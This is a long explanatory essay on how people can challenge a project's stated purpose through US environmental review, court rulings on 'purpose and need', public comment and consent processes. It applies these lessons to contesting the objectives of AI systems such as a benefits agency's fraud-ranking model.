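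The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the company, and alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The statutes cited at the head of the complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance, not charitable purposes, so the state can seek penalties and better safeguards without asking a judge to decide what would benefit all of humanity.

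## How does environmental review let people question a project's purpose?

Few laws require an AI developer to publish what a system is for, compare it with other ways of doing the job and hear objections before launch. American federal agencies have had to do this for projects such as dams, roads and logging plans since the 1970s, under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The act covers projects that an agency builds, funds or permits, including many private ones. If an agency expects a project to affect the environment significantly, it must first write an *impact statement* describing the project's purpose, the alternatives and their likely effects. The agency may still choose a harmful option, but outsiders can challenge the purpose before it decides, and judges can cancel an approval if the agency defined the purpose so narrowly that only one option could meet it.

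### From notice to decision

Most federal decisions get much less scrutiny than this. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (Hart, 2022), a report for Congress, cites an official estimate that only about 1 per cent of the actions covered by NEPA need a full impact statement. Another 4 per cent get a shorter assessment, and agencies exempt the remaining 95 per cent as types of action that normally do little harm.

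*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) describes the full process as it worked until 2025. The agency publishes a notice that describes the project, gives the reasons for it and invites comments. In this early stage, called *scoping*, it decides which issues and alternatives to study. It then publishes a draft that compares the proposal with the alternatives and with "no action", or carrying on as before. Anyone can comment on the draft. The agency considers the comments, responds to them and revises the text, then issues a final statement and a *record of decision* announcing its choice.

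An airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, went through these steps quickly, according to *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The local port authority wanted to attract a cargo airline, Burlington Air Express, and in February 1989 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve the building work. The FAA released a draft statement in January 1990 and held a hearing. Over the next six weeks, a residents' group sent 25 letters and individuals sent more than 300. The FAA published the final statement in May, with the letters in a second volume. It approved the expansion in July, and the residents went to court five days later.

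NEPA does not mention lawsuits, but judges hear them under a general statute on the conduct of federal agencies. Anyone may comment, but only people who meet the federal tests for standing may sue. Judges generally refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised with the agency, so a person who thinks a project has the wrong purpose needs to say so during the comment period. According to Hart, a judge who finds a violation can send the decision back to the agency or block the project.

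### Why the stated purpose governs the rest

Every impact statement includes a passage on *purpose and need*, which explains what the project is for. AASHTO's *Defining the Purpose and Need and Determining the Range of Alternatives* (2016), a handbook from the association of state transport departments, calls defining the purpose and need one of the most consequential decisions in the process. An agency can drop any alternative that doesn't meet the stated purpose without studying it in detail.

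Suppose a town has long queues at its only bridge. If the project's purpose is to get people across the river faster, the agency has to consider a second bridge, a ferry, a bus lane and a rush-hour toll. If the purpose is to provide a new four-lane bridge, the agency no longer has to consider the ferry, the bus lane or the toll, and residents can discuss only where the bridge should go. The bridge may still be built even if they win every argument about noise and fish.

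The D.C. Circuit set the usual limit on an agency's power to define a project's objectives in the Toledo case. An agency may not define them so narrowly that only one of the environmentally benign options within its power could achieve them, because the environmental impact statement would then be "a foreordained formality". It also may not define them so broadly that the alternatives are endless. Judges accept any reasonable objective within these limits, so a challenger must show that the agency's purpose is unreasonable, not just that another would be better. AASHTO advises agencies to support their choice with legislation, earlier plans, data and public comments.

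Earlier plans can settle a project's purpose before most people hear of the project. Highway agencies may take the purpose, and even a first round of eliminated alternatives, from a regional transport plan. But Mandelker points out in *The National Environmental Policy Act* that Congress has exempted federal decisions on those plans from NEPA. Highway law entitles the public to take part in defining the purpose "as early as practicable", though a resident who joins then may be contesting a plan that officials adopted years before.

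### A cargo hub, a reservoir and a landfill

The Toledo residents argued that Burlington could stay at its existing base in Fort Wayne, Indiana. The FAA had not studied that option in detail and had compared approving the expansion only with doing nothing. Judge Clarence Thomas wrote the opinion upholding the FAA. He reasoned that Congress had told the agency to encourage cargo hubs, not to decide where they should go, and that an agency should take account of an applicant's own aims. He therefore defined the FAA's goal as helping to launch a hub in Toledo and boost the city's economy, which an airport in Indiana could not do.

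Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, pointed out that the impact statement had mentioned economic growth only as a benefit of the expansion, so the judge had added that part of the goal himself. Judge James Buckley, dissenting, objected that the FAA had accepted the airline's "Toledo-or-bust" position without testing it. The FAA's approval stood, and the port authority could build. The residents won only a minor point under a conflict-of-interest rule, which required a disclosure statement from the consultants who had prepared the documents.

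Challengers did better in the Seventh Circuit's *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to create a reservoir for itself and a neighbouring rural water district. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had to issue the permit, considered only single sources that could supply both. This excluded, for instance, connecting Marion to an existing pipeline seven miles from its treatment plant and finding the district's water elsewhere. The Corps never stated that the project's purpose was to supply both from a single source, so the lower court had to infer it.

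The appeals court held that the dam's real purpose was to supply water, and that an agency could not "contrive a purpose so slender" that it excluded the competing options. The judges thought a single reservoir might well be the best answer, but said that neither the Corps nor the public could know until someone had examined the others. The landowners who had sued got the permit cancelled, but the court did not rule against the dam itself, and the Corps could have approved it again after a proper comparison.

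In *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a project purpose that mostly reflected a private company's goals. Kaiser, a mining company, planned the country's largest landfill near Joshua Tree National Park in California and wanted to swap land with the Bureau of Land Management, a federal agency. The Bureau's impact statement listed four purposes: meeting the region's need for landfill, earning long-term income from the landfill, finding a use for the mine's by-products, and planning the future of the old company town. The court found that only the first was a public need. The Bureau studied six options in detail, and all except "no action" led to a landfill. It had considered others, such as diverting waste or putting the landfill elsewhere, but dropped them because they did not meet Kaiser's objectives.

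The judges upheld an order undoing the land swap, partly for this reason and partly because the Bureau had ignored the landfill when it valued its own land. One critic quoted in the California Planning & Development Report expected the case to come back years later unless the project's supporters gave up first, defeated "not by substance but by interminable process". Kaiser had first proposed the swap in 1989. Nobody built the landfill, and the county agency that had agreed to buy the site gave up on it in 2013, although demand for landfill had also fallen.

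These courts disagreed about how far a private applicant may shape a public agency's purpose. The Seventh Circuit told agencies to look to a project's general goal, a test Judge Thomas had rejected because he could not see who was supposed to distinguish general goals from specific ones. Kirsch and Rippy suggest separating need from purpose. If a region lacks electricity and a company wants to build a nuclear reactor, the need is for electricity, and the agency must study other ways of supplying it. The purpose of the agency's own action is to license a reactor, and that purpose helps explain its final choice. If the agency merges the two, the reactor can look like the only way to meet the need.

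Unlike the courts in Houston and The Hague, the Seventh and Ninth Circuits each ruled against a public body because of how it had defined its goal. They asked only whether the agency's definition had excluded reasonable options, so they didn't have to decide what the goal should be. This makes the judge's task much less political. It also limits what a challenger can win, because an agency that studies the other options honestly may keep its original plan.

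### New limits since 2023

Since Congress amended NEPA in June 2023, the act has required alternatives to be technically and economically feasible and to "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", so a project's purpose limits the alternatives by statute. Agencies normally have two years to complete an impact statement and a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. The amendments helped objectors in one respect, by requiring the opening notice to ask for comments on alternatives.

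Much of the rest of the process came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued in 1978. They required agencies to evaluate "all reasonable alternatives" and respond to comments on the draft. The council withdrew its regulations in 2025, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025) notes, and confirmed the withdrawal in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some of these, including the Interior Department's, no longer require public comment on a draft. Without a government-wide duty to respond, people who question a project's purpose may again be consulted with no assurance of an answer.

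In May 2025, the Supreme Court also told judges to intervene less. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, intended mainly to carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit had faulted the federal rail regulator for not studying the effects of the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that decision 8–0 because those effects belonged to separate projects, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The majority summed up the judge's role under NEPA as "Deference", including to agencies' choices about which feasible alternatives to examine and how thoroughly.

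The case was not about a statement of purpose, so the rule against unreasonably narrow objectives survives. But judges now have more reason to side with the agency when a purpose is borderline, and challengers who win may gain less. The Court recognised that a judge who finds a violation need not always cancel the approval while the agency corrects the violation, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* explains. In *Simmons*, cancellation was all the landowners won. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in December 2025 would go further by cutting the time to sue to 150 days and restricting judges' power to stop projects.

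### Do lawsuits cause the delay?

Supporters of these changes argue that letting so many people object has made building anything too slow. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says activists have used the courts for years to delay development, and staff of a congressional committee have called NEPA suits a form of "lawfare".

Ruple and Race tested this claim with government data for 2001 to 2013. Their tables show 1,499 lawsuits filed, or about 115 a year, though their abstract calls these court opinions. They estimate that agencies made about 51,000 decisions a year under NEPA, so challengers sued over roughly one in 450. The number of suits fell from 138 in 2001 to 96 in 2013. Environmental groups won more often than other challengers, which suggests they did not sue indiscriminately.

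The figure of one in 450 is a poor guide to dams and pipelines, because most of those decisions were routine exemptions. For final impact statements, Ruple and Race compare 452 court rulings on adequacy with 2,803 statements, a rate of 16.1 per cent. That is more than 70 times the rate for decisions in general, and it leaves out suits that the parties settled or dropped. Between 2005 and 2013, judges found 6.9 per cent of final statements inadequate. In a 2023 study of 355 large energy and transport projects, Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson found that opponents had challenged 28 per cent of them in court, including nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, where delay can also harm the environment.

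Agencies spend far longer writing impact statements than defending them. The median statement took 43 months, and a quarter took more than six years. The median lawsuit took 23 months, so if one statement in six leads to a suit of that length, litigation adds an average of about four months per statement. A suit does not automatically halt a project. Challengers obtained a temporary order in 128 cases, about 9 per cent of those filed. But a lender may refuse to pay for construction while any case is pending.

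The critics' better argument is that the fear of being sued makes environmental impact statements slow to prepare. Officials who do not know which omission a judge will object to have an incentive to include everything. The regulations had set limits of 150 and 300 pages long before the 2023 amendments set the same ones, and Hart reports that statements commonly exceeded them. The statement for the Utah railway was more than 3,600 pages long. The Supreme Court's majority blamed this kind of excess on agencies trying to protect themselves from lawsuits.

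Ruple and Race warn against rushing reviews, because agencies that took less time tended to be sued more. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years per environmental impact statement and faced 1.4 times its expected share of lawsuits, while the Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and faced 0.3 times its share. But a critic could read the same numbers as proof that slow, exhaustive paperwork benefits the agency. The pattern is also weak, because it rests on eight agencies, is not statistically significant, and doesn't hold for the Department of Energy, which was both fast and seldom sued.

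Restricting who may sue would probably reduce delay less than its supporters hope. By the time of the appeal in *Simmons*, the Sierra Club had dropped out, and the seven remaining challengers were local landowners. Even a strict standing rule would admit someone whose fields the project would flood. The litigation had by then gone on for five years, partly because the Corps ignored the first judge, who had asked why it assumed a single source. One successful plaintiff is enough to stop a project, so delay depends more on what judges may order and how predictable their standards are than on how many people may sue.

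### An impact statement for an AI system

In an equivalent process, the invented benefits agency would start by giving notice that it pays some claimants too much and others too little, and asking what it should do about this. On Kirsch and Rippy's distinction, the need is to correct wrong payments, and a model that ranks claims by the chance of overpayment is one way to meet part of that need.

The agency would then have to study real alternatives, such as a model that looks for underpayments as well as overpayments, random checks of claims, or a simpler claim form that prevents errors. An underpaid claimant could propose the first alternative without having received a decision on her claim. The EU's AI Act does not require this comparison.

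One alternative would be not to deploy a system. To assess that option fairly, the agency would need to compare the system with how well its current staff do, a comparison that was still disputed after Amsterdam's pilot. It would also have to acknowledge that if it did nothing, claimants would keep receiving the wrong amounts.

The agency could still try to narrow its review by announcing that its purpose was to recover overpayments. That would rule out every alternative that helped the underpaid, just as the ferry was ruled out. A judge who followed *Simmons* might call that purpose too narrow for an agency whose job is to pay people correctly, while a judge who followed *Busey* might defer to it. If a vendor helped write the specification, the purpose might include features that only its own product has, which would resemble the landfill case.

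The comparison has limits. Most people who live near an airport can work out that a new runway will affect them. A carer has no such warning that a hiring screen will mark her down, and she is unlikely to see a notice in an official journal. A law built like NEPA also would not apply if the employer needed no federal permit or funding.

The greater difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a dam, can keep changing after it is built. A deployer who changed it every week would produce about 187 versions in the median time it takes to write an impact statement. NEPA requires a supplementary statement when a project changes substantially, but agencies completed only about 25 final ones a year between 2001 and 2013. A workable rule for AI would have to ignore routine retraining but apply when the deployer changes what the system predicts, how it weighs different errors or whom it covers. Otherwise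 the deployer could win approval for one objective and gradually move to another.

Software is easy to change, which also weakens the case for settling everything before launch. A flooded valley is hard to restore, so opponents of a dam have to make their case before construction, using forecasts. A benefits agency can switch its system off, though that will not undo the harm to people already wrongly accused. And the best evidence against an objective often appears only once the system is in use, as it did with the hospital algorithm. Claimants who failed to stop a system before launch could return a year later with its results, as long as someone was still required to hear them.

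## Does taking part in environmental review change what is decided?

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which Sherry Arnstein published in July 1969, five months before Congress passed NEPA, is still the usual standard for judging tokenism. Arnstein had advised the federal housing department on involving residents in plans to rebuild poor city districts. She sorted participation into eight rungs by how much power it gave people. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or correct their attitudes. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism. Residents share the decision or make it themselves only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

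Arnstein classes consultation as tokenism, and that includes public comment on a draft impact statement, however carefully an agency reads the letters. The label fairly describes how much power commenters hold, but it is a poor measure of their influence, because officials may adopt a good idea from a letter they were free to ignore. A residents' board with full control, meanwhile, may approve the plan that officials would have chosen anyway. The English pupils of 2020 had no formal role in the decision, yet they got a grading objective withdrawn in four days. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a legal right to advise, but its visible effect was limited to a list of variables.

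### Two studies of American comments

Researchers have measured the influence of public comments by comparing what agencies proposed with what they decided after hearing from the public. In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) examined 108 impact statement processes spanning 22 years and found that comments had led to substantive changes in 62 per cent of them. Agencies altered the alternatives in 78 cases and credited public comments in 69 of those. They altered their plans for *mitigation*, the measures that reduce a project's harm, in 45 cases and credited comments every time. (The 69 cases are 64 per cent of 108, about two more statements than the reported 62 per cent implies.) In a newspaper article, Stava, Emerson and colleagues used the results to answer critics who call public comment a waste of time.

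Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They compared the draft statement, the public comments and the final statement for each of 27 water and energy projects in California, using software they had trained to sort sentences into seven topics, such as water, habitat and climate change. They reasoned that if agencies were absorbing the comments, the final statements would give more space to the topics the public had raised. The comments often had a different emphasis from the drafts, but the final statements kept almost exactly the same emphasis as the drafts, and none of the average changes was distinguishable from zero.

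These results are compatible because a project can change substantially while the share of text devoted to each topic stays almost the same. A typical statement in the California sample had about 5,450 sentences, and the software could assign a topic to roughly 1,960 of them. Suppose a fifth of those 1,960 concern wildlife. After reading the comments, the agency removes half the turbines from a wind farm to protect eagles and adds 20 sentences explaining the change. Wildlife's share rises from 20 per cent to 20.8. Stava and colleagues would count this as a substantive change, while Ulibarri and colleagues would detect almost no change. The California researchers acknowledged that an agency could even reverse its conclusion about an endangered species in the same number of words, though they saw no substantial reversals in the cases they read by hand.

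The two teams also counted different things. If a statement attracts 100 comments and one of them persuades the agency to move a road, Stava and colleagues record a success, even though the other 99 changed nothing. Ulibarri and colleagues cite earlier research by Adam Eckerd, who found that agencies only minimally acknowledged more than half of comments, and up to 80 per cent at some agencies.

The more serious weakness in the 62 per cent figure is that it relies on agencies' own accounts of why they made changes. An agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to record that it listened to the public. Agencies also change projects because money runs out, a survey turns up something new, or another department objects in private. Agencies credited the public with all 45 changes to mitigation, but at least some probably had one of these other causes. Perhaps officials explain a change in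 writing mainly when they can present it as a reply to someone.

Comparing drafts with final texts can also understate the public's influence. Agencies invite suggestions during scoping, and experienced officials can guess what objectors will say, so Ulibarri and colleagues point out that a draft may already reflect the public's concerns. Pettit's editors influence writers in the same unseen way. Few records of the scoping stage are public, so nobody can say how large this bias is.

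Together, the studies make it likely that comments often alter the details of American projects, though less often than agencies' own accounts suggest. This may become harder to check because the Interior Department's 2025 procedures make the draft statement optional, a change the environmental law group Earthjustice complained about in its response. Without a draft, researchers have no earlier text to compare with the final statement.

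### Mitigation, alternatives and purpose

The kind of change the comments produced matters a good deal to someone who wants to contest an objective. The table uses the earlier example of a town with long queues at its only bridge, and gives the figures Stava and colleagues report for changes that agencies credited to comments.

| What changes | In the town with the crowded bridge | How often |
|---|---|---|
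| Mitigation | Builders stop work while fish are spawning | 45 of 108 statements |
| The alternatives | The agency moves the new bridge downstream, or adds a ferry to the study | 69 of 108 |
| The preferred alternative | The agency chooses the ferry | 11 per cent, or 21 of 104 |
| The purpose | "Build a four-lane bridge" becomes "get people across the river" | No figure |
| Whether to go ahead | The town drops the project | No figure |

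The abstract gives two inconsistent figures for how often agencies chose a new preferred alternative, about a ninth of cases and 21 of 104 (20 per cent). The lower figure may cover only options that were entirely new. Either way, agencies switched to a different option much less often than they adjusted existing ones.

Many of the changes to alternatives are probably small. In the California statements, Ulibarri and colleagues often found that an agency had considered ten or more possibilities during scoping but studied only three in the draft: doing nothing, the proposal, and a slight variation on the proposal. Even when a draft included more, they thought it clear that only one or two were seriously considered. A commenter who gets the slight variation adopted has changed the alternatives but not the purpose they were designed to serve.

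Nobody appears to have counted how often comments lead an American agency to rewrite a project's purpose. British health care offers a rough comparison, because researchers there counted changes to the main decision separately. *Public consultation changes guidance on the use of health‐care interventions* reports that the committee responsible for national guidance on medical procedures changed its draft after 74.3 per cent of consultations and changed the category of its main recommendation after 2.7 per cent. It also reports that relatively few responses had challenged the main recommendation, so the low figure partly reflects what people asked for.

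People commenting on a dam or a road may hold back for a similar reason, since its purpose can look settled by then. The *NEPA Effectiveness Study*, a 1997 review by the Council on Environmental Quality, found that agencies sometimes consulted only after they had effectively made the decision. It warned that people who felt unheard might oppose even worthwhile projects.

Abandoned projects are especially easy to miss. Ulibarri and colleagues could study only projects with a final statement, so their sample would not include a project whose sponsor gave up after a hostile hearing. A well-known example from NEPA's early years is the barge canal that the Army Corps of Engineers had been digging across Florida since 1964. According to *NEPA Success Stories*, the new council studied the canal and concluded that it could badly damage the region's ecology. President Nixon halted the project in January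 1971. But local campaigners had been fighting it for years, and a federal judge had just ordered work to stop, so the review was only one of several pressures on the president.

Protest has stopped projects in China where formal participation could not. *Public participation in China's EIA process and the regulation of environmental disputes* (Johnson, 2020) reports that local officials often skip or stage consultation. In one Shanghai case, only 6 of the 40 people consulted lived nearby, and officials advised those six not to tell their neighbours. Since the law promises participation, residents can cite its absence to justify demonstrations, as thousands did against a chemical plant in Xiamen in 2007. The protesters won, and the company built the plant farther down the coast, where it caught fire in 2015. The protest changed the plant's location but not its purpose, and other people bore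 the risk. Johnson concludes that participation in China works mainly as a blunt tool for expelling unpopular projects from a neighbourhood, and that it favours communities with the resources to organise.

### When participation works better

Comment periods are among the least demanding forms of participation, and more intensive forms seem to do better. *The Effects of Public Participation*, part of a 2008 review by the US National Research Council, concluded that participation on average improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions and people's capacity to take part in later ones. It also found that results varied widely with the process, and that a bad process could leave things worse than no participation would.

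Their largest source was a study of 239 American cases by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, who ranked the methods from public hearings, through advisory committees, to negotiation and mediation. They rated fewer than a quarter of the hearings highly successful, compared with more than 90 per cent of the negotiations. However, negotiators sometimes reached agreement by leaving out awkward participants or issues. The invented benefits agency, for example, might reach an agreement that satisfied everyone present by negotiating with only one claimants' charity and agreeing with it not to discuss underpayments.

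Time and staff support also seem to help. Judith Bradbury reviewed advisory boards at sites where the US Department of Energy was cleaning up waste from nuclear weapons production. The two boards that met for two days every other month and had technical committees scored highly on every measure. Boards that had technical committees but met for three or four hours a month scored only slightly above average, and boards with neither long meetings nor committees scored lowest.

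Most of this evidence measures whether participants were satisfied, not whether they affected the decision. An experiment by Joseph Arvai shows that people can be more supportive of the same decision merely because they are told the public contributed to it. Arvai gave 378 people the same information about a plan by NASA, the American space agency, to launch a nuclear generator into space. Some read that experts had made the decision, and others that experts and the public had contributed equally. The second group supported the decision more, though both groups ranked the generator's risks similarly. A deployer could therefore use reports of participation to win approval without giving up any control.

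What people do can also differ from what they tell researchers. Participants in 20 estuaries with a federal programme of joint planning reported more trust and fairness than people in 10 estuaries without one, but they cooperated less in carrying out the plans. The National Academies reviewers suggest several explanations, including that the programme may have attracted estuaries with harder problems. They also caution that people who study participation tend to favour it, which may have kept some negative findings from being published.

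### Whose comments prevail

*Evaluating the Impact of Public Participation Framing on Decision Outcomes* (Maxam and Péti, 2026) examines which individual comments officials acted on in two South African *strategic environmental assessments*. Such assessments consider a whole programme of development before anyone proposes a particular project. One of the two covered wind and solar power, and the other covered the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope. The researchers sorted 100 comments into requests for information, statements of a problem, and proposals for a solution.

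Proposals were the comments most likely to lead to a change. After controlling for who commented and on which assessment, the odds that a request for information would lead to a change were about 6 per cent of the odds for a proposal. Statements of a problem also seemed less likely than proposals to lead to a change, but that difference could have been due to chance. In a sample of 30 comments that the researchers coded in more detail, 9 of 15 proposals led to some change, compared with 2 of 9 requests for information.

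This puts people who don't know the language of planning at a disadvantage. One resident pointed out that farmers would no longer be able to use electric fences against predators and asked, "what will happen to us?" Maxam and Péti classed this as a request for information, although it identified a flaw in the design and officials made a small change in response. An underpaid claimant who asks an agency why nobody noticed her missing money is in a similar position. A consultant would instead propose retraining the model on a different label, which an official could act on.

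The study is little help in estimating how often officials ignore people, because Maxam and Péti left out comments that had received no clear response. None of the 100 comments called for a development to be rejected outright, which is the most direct way to contest its purpose. The researchers' influence score awards points for the commenter's status and for proposing a solution, as well as for results, so two comments from government bodies counted as highly influential even though they changed nothing. Their statistical test of actual changes is more reliable, and it found no significant difference between government bodies and either local residents or non-governmental organisations. The study covered only two assessments, so this result could easily differ elsewhere.

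American research gives more reason to worry about unequal influence. Eckerd found that agencies were more likely to give a substantive answer to an organised group than to a single resident. Other studies that Ulibarri and colleagues cite found that larger and wealthier organisations tend to shape the decision, while the people who attend meetings often do not.

Public participation can change a decision only if someone takes part. *Assessing project approval procedures as formalised forms of public participation* reports that in Germany, 71.8 per cent of the industrial permit procedures that authorities opened to the public attracted no participation. It estimates that about four in five of the procedures used to approve projects such as roads and railways did attract participation, largely because recognised environmental associations routinely take part. Associations with staff and a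 legal role can watch for notices that a resident is unlikely to see. An invitation to comment on a fraud detector might likewise get no replies unless some organisation routinely looked for such invitations.

Those who turn up can be very unlike their neighbours. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer matched the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston with voter records. Speakers were older than other voters, more often male, and much more likely to own their homes. Only about 15 per cent spoke in favour of the proposed housing, although voters in the same places had been far more sympathetic to affordable housing in a 2010 referendum. Most of the people who would have moved into the new homes lived elsewhere and did not know they had anything to gain.

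These hearings concerned local housing rather than federal impact statements, but they show a problem with moving participants up Arnstein's ladder. If the Boston speakers had controlled the decisions, which is the ladder's top rung, future tenants would have been worse off than under an official who only listened to the speakers. A school authority that let current parents set the objective of its admissions software could similarly harm children whose parents have not yet applied.

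### Independent hearings in Quebec

In an American review, the agency that wants to approve a project usually also runs the consultation and weighs the comments. Quebec separates these roles. Its Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement (BAPE), founded in 1978, is an independent public body that investigates projects and holds hearings. A resident, a group or a municipality can ask for a hearing. The commissioners, who can demand documents, first let the public question the developer and government departments. Several weeks later, people return to give their views. The commissioners then write a public report for the environment minister, and the cabinet makes the decision.

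Under this arrangement, people get answers before they have to argue, and the government must publicly accept or reject a reasoned report. A commission can also examine whether a project is justified at all. In 2020 one heard a proposal to liquefy natural gas on the Saguenay river for export. The developer argued that the gas would replace coal abroad and so reduce emissions. More than 2,500 people and organisations submitted briefs. In its March 2021 report, the commission doubted that the gas would reliably replace dirtier fuels and warned that it might delay customers' move to renewable energy. The commission found that the risks outweighed the benefits. The government rejected the project that July, largely because the developer had not shown that it would help the climate.

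It is hard to know how much the BAPE contributed to the refusal, because a major investor had pulled out before the hearings, and students and scientists had campaigned against the plant for years. *Public participation in EA and its impact on decision-making* (Gauthier and Simard, 2026) outlines research on a database of more than 400 Quebec projects. This should be better evidence than one famous refusal, but the conference abstract gives no results.

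A review body's independence protects a hearing only if one is held. In 2023 the Quebec government changed the production thresholds that trigger a review of battery factories. The plant planned near Montreal by the Swedish company Northvolt then fell just below the threshold, and the BAPE, Quebec's environmental hearings bureau, never examined it. An independent forum for contesting AI objectives would have the same weakness if ministers could decide, case by case, which systems it covered.

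### Consent and benefit agreements

Some Indigenous peoples have a stronger case than other commenters because a project would use land they own or have a legal claim to. The 2007 United Nations declaration on their rights calls on governments to seek their free, prior and informed consent before approving such projects. The declaration is not binding in itself, and most countries' laws require only consultation.

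The Trans Mountain pipeline in western Canada shows how much that difference matters. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal cancelled the government's approval of a major expansion, partly because officials had done little more than take notes when they met First Nations along the route. The government held more meetings, added some accommodations and approved the expansion again in 2019. The court upheld the new approval, noting that the duty to consult does not give anyone a veto. Like the landowners in *Simmons*, the First Nations had won a better process, but in their case the project still went ahead, and the expanded pipeline began carrying oil in 2024.

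A right of consent lets a community reject the purpose of a project. In 2022, British Columbia agreed that the Eskay Creek gold mine could reopen only with the consent of the Tahltan people, who carry out their own assessment of it. Such agreements are still rare. A right of consent ranks well above consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but it does not settle who speaks for the community when its members disagree.

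More often, a community negotiates a *benefit agreement*, a contract in which a developer promises jobs, payments or environmental protection and the community usually promises its support. At Voisey's Bay in Labrador, a mining company wanted to extract a large nickel deposit quickly. The Innu and Inuit, who had unresolved claims to the land, wanted work that would last. In 1997 they obtained a court order that stopped the company building a road and an airstrip. In 2002 they signed agreements for a mine with a much smaller mill, which would spread the ore and the jobs over more years. This changed the project's objective, which commenters on American impact statements seem to achieve very rarely.

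Benefit agreements have drawbacks for outsiders, and sometimes for members of the communities that sign them. Neighbours without a land claim take no part in the negotiations, and many agreements are confidential. A community that has promised its support may also be unable to object later if the harm is worse than expected.

Without consent rights or a contract, even a large and well-organised response can have little effect on a decision. Bears Ears in Utah was the first US national monument created at the request of Indigenous governments. In 2017 the Interior Department invited comments on whether to reduce protection for it and other monuments, and received more than two million. *An equity and environmental justice assessment of anti-science actions* reports that a senior official training staff to assess the comments told them that, "barring a surprise", nobody would submit new information.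 President Trump cut the monument by about 85 per cent that December, and President Biden restored it in 2021. In November 2026 the Bureau of Land Management proposed shortening comment periods on the land it manages and removing some of the legal leverage that tribes and states hold over its decisions, according to Planetizen's *New BLM proposal would slash public comment periods, environmental protections* (2026).

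Like Chicago's teachers, the Innu and Inuit could bargain because the other side needed their cooperation. The company could not safely build while the question of the land was unsettled. A benefits agency already holds its claimants' records and needs no permission to rank them, so claimants would have such leverage only if a law required their representatives' agreement before the agency could turn the system on.

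## Who gets their way when anyone may comment on a proposed rule?

Claimants who can't stop a benefits agency can still write to it if the law requires the agency to ask for their views. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most American federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. This procedure, called *notice and comment*, is the nearest thing the United States has to universal standing over a policy's aims, because a commenter doesn't have to show an injury, belong to a recognised group or live in the country.

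Comments on an impact statement usually concern one dam or road, but a rule can bind a whole industry. Agencies finalised more than 3,000 rules in 2023, while Congress enacted about 30 laws, according to *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024).

### What an agency owes a commenter

The act itself imposes modest duties on an agency, which must consider the relevant comments and publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Judges have added a duty to answer any comment that raises a significant problem. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court held that a rule is normally unlawful if the agency has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

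An agency's duty to answer a comment depends on the argument it makes, however many people make it. Marcum and Paine, who both used to answer comments for the federal government, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Holm and Goodwin write in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (2025) that judges generally fault agencies only for ignoring technical evidence or arguments about competing interests. A letter about what a policy has done to someone's family or town carries little legal weight, though most people without special training object this way.

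Suppose the invented benefits agency were federal and proposed a rule to rank claims by the chance of an overpayment. Fifty thousand people write to call this unfair, and one charity sends an analysis suggesting that as many claims are underpaid as overpaid. The agency can deal with the 50,000 letters in one sentence. It has to give the charity a reason, but "Congress told us to protect public money" might be enough. Anyone who gets a bad answer or no answer still needs ordinary federal standing to sue. An underpaid claimant could therefore have an undisputed right to comment but no way to enforce it.

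People can also petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, which lets them raise an aim that the agency has not proposed. People who were underpaid could ask for a rule requiring a search for arrears. The agency would have to explain a refusal briefly, but judges seldom overturn one.

### Business, wealth and legal skill

In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that comments from businesses influenced the final rules and other comments did not. Business influence rose with the business share of the commenters.

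The category "business" includes both village banks and JP Morgan, so Carpenter and colleagues measured wealth directly. They collected all 264,709 comments on 239 sets of rules that seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. They excluded comments from individuals, most of which were form letters, and matched 52,672 of the rest to 5,869 organisations whose finances they could look up.

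Richer organisations were more likely to comment. About 12 per cent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of nonprofits outside banking. Nonprofits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, while those that did not had about $9 million.

The researchers measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of ten words or more that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Each extra legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of these words. Among publicly traded companies, legal and technical skill seemed to explain much of the link between wealth and success, while campaign donations and lobbying budgets explained hardly any. The researchers used volunteers as a proxy for members, and found that nonprofits with many volunteers did no better than those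 with few.

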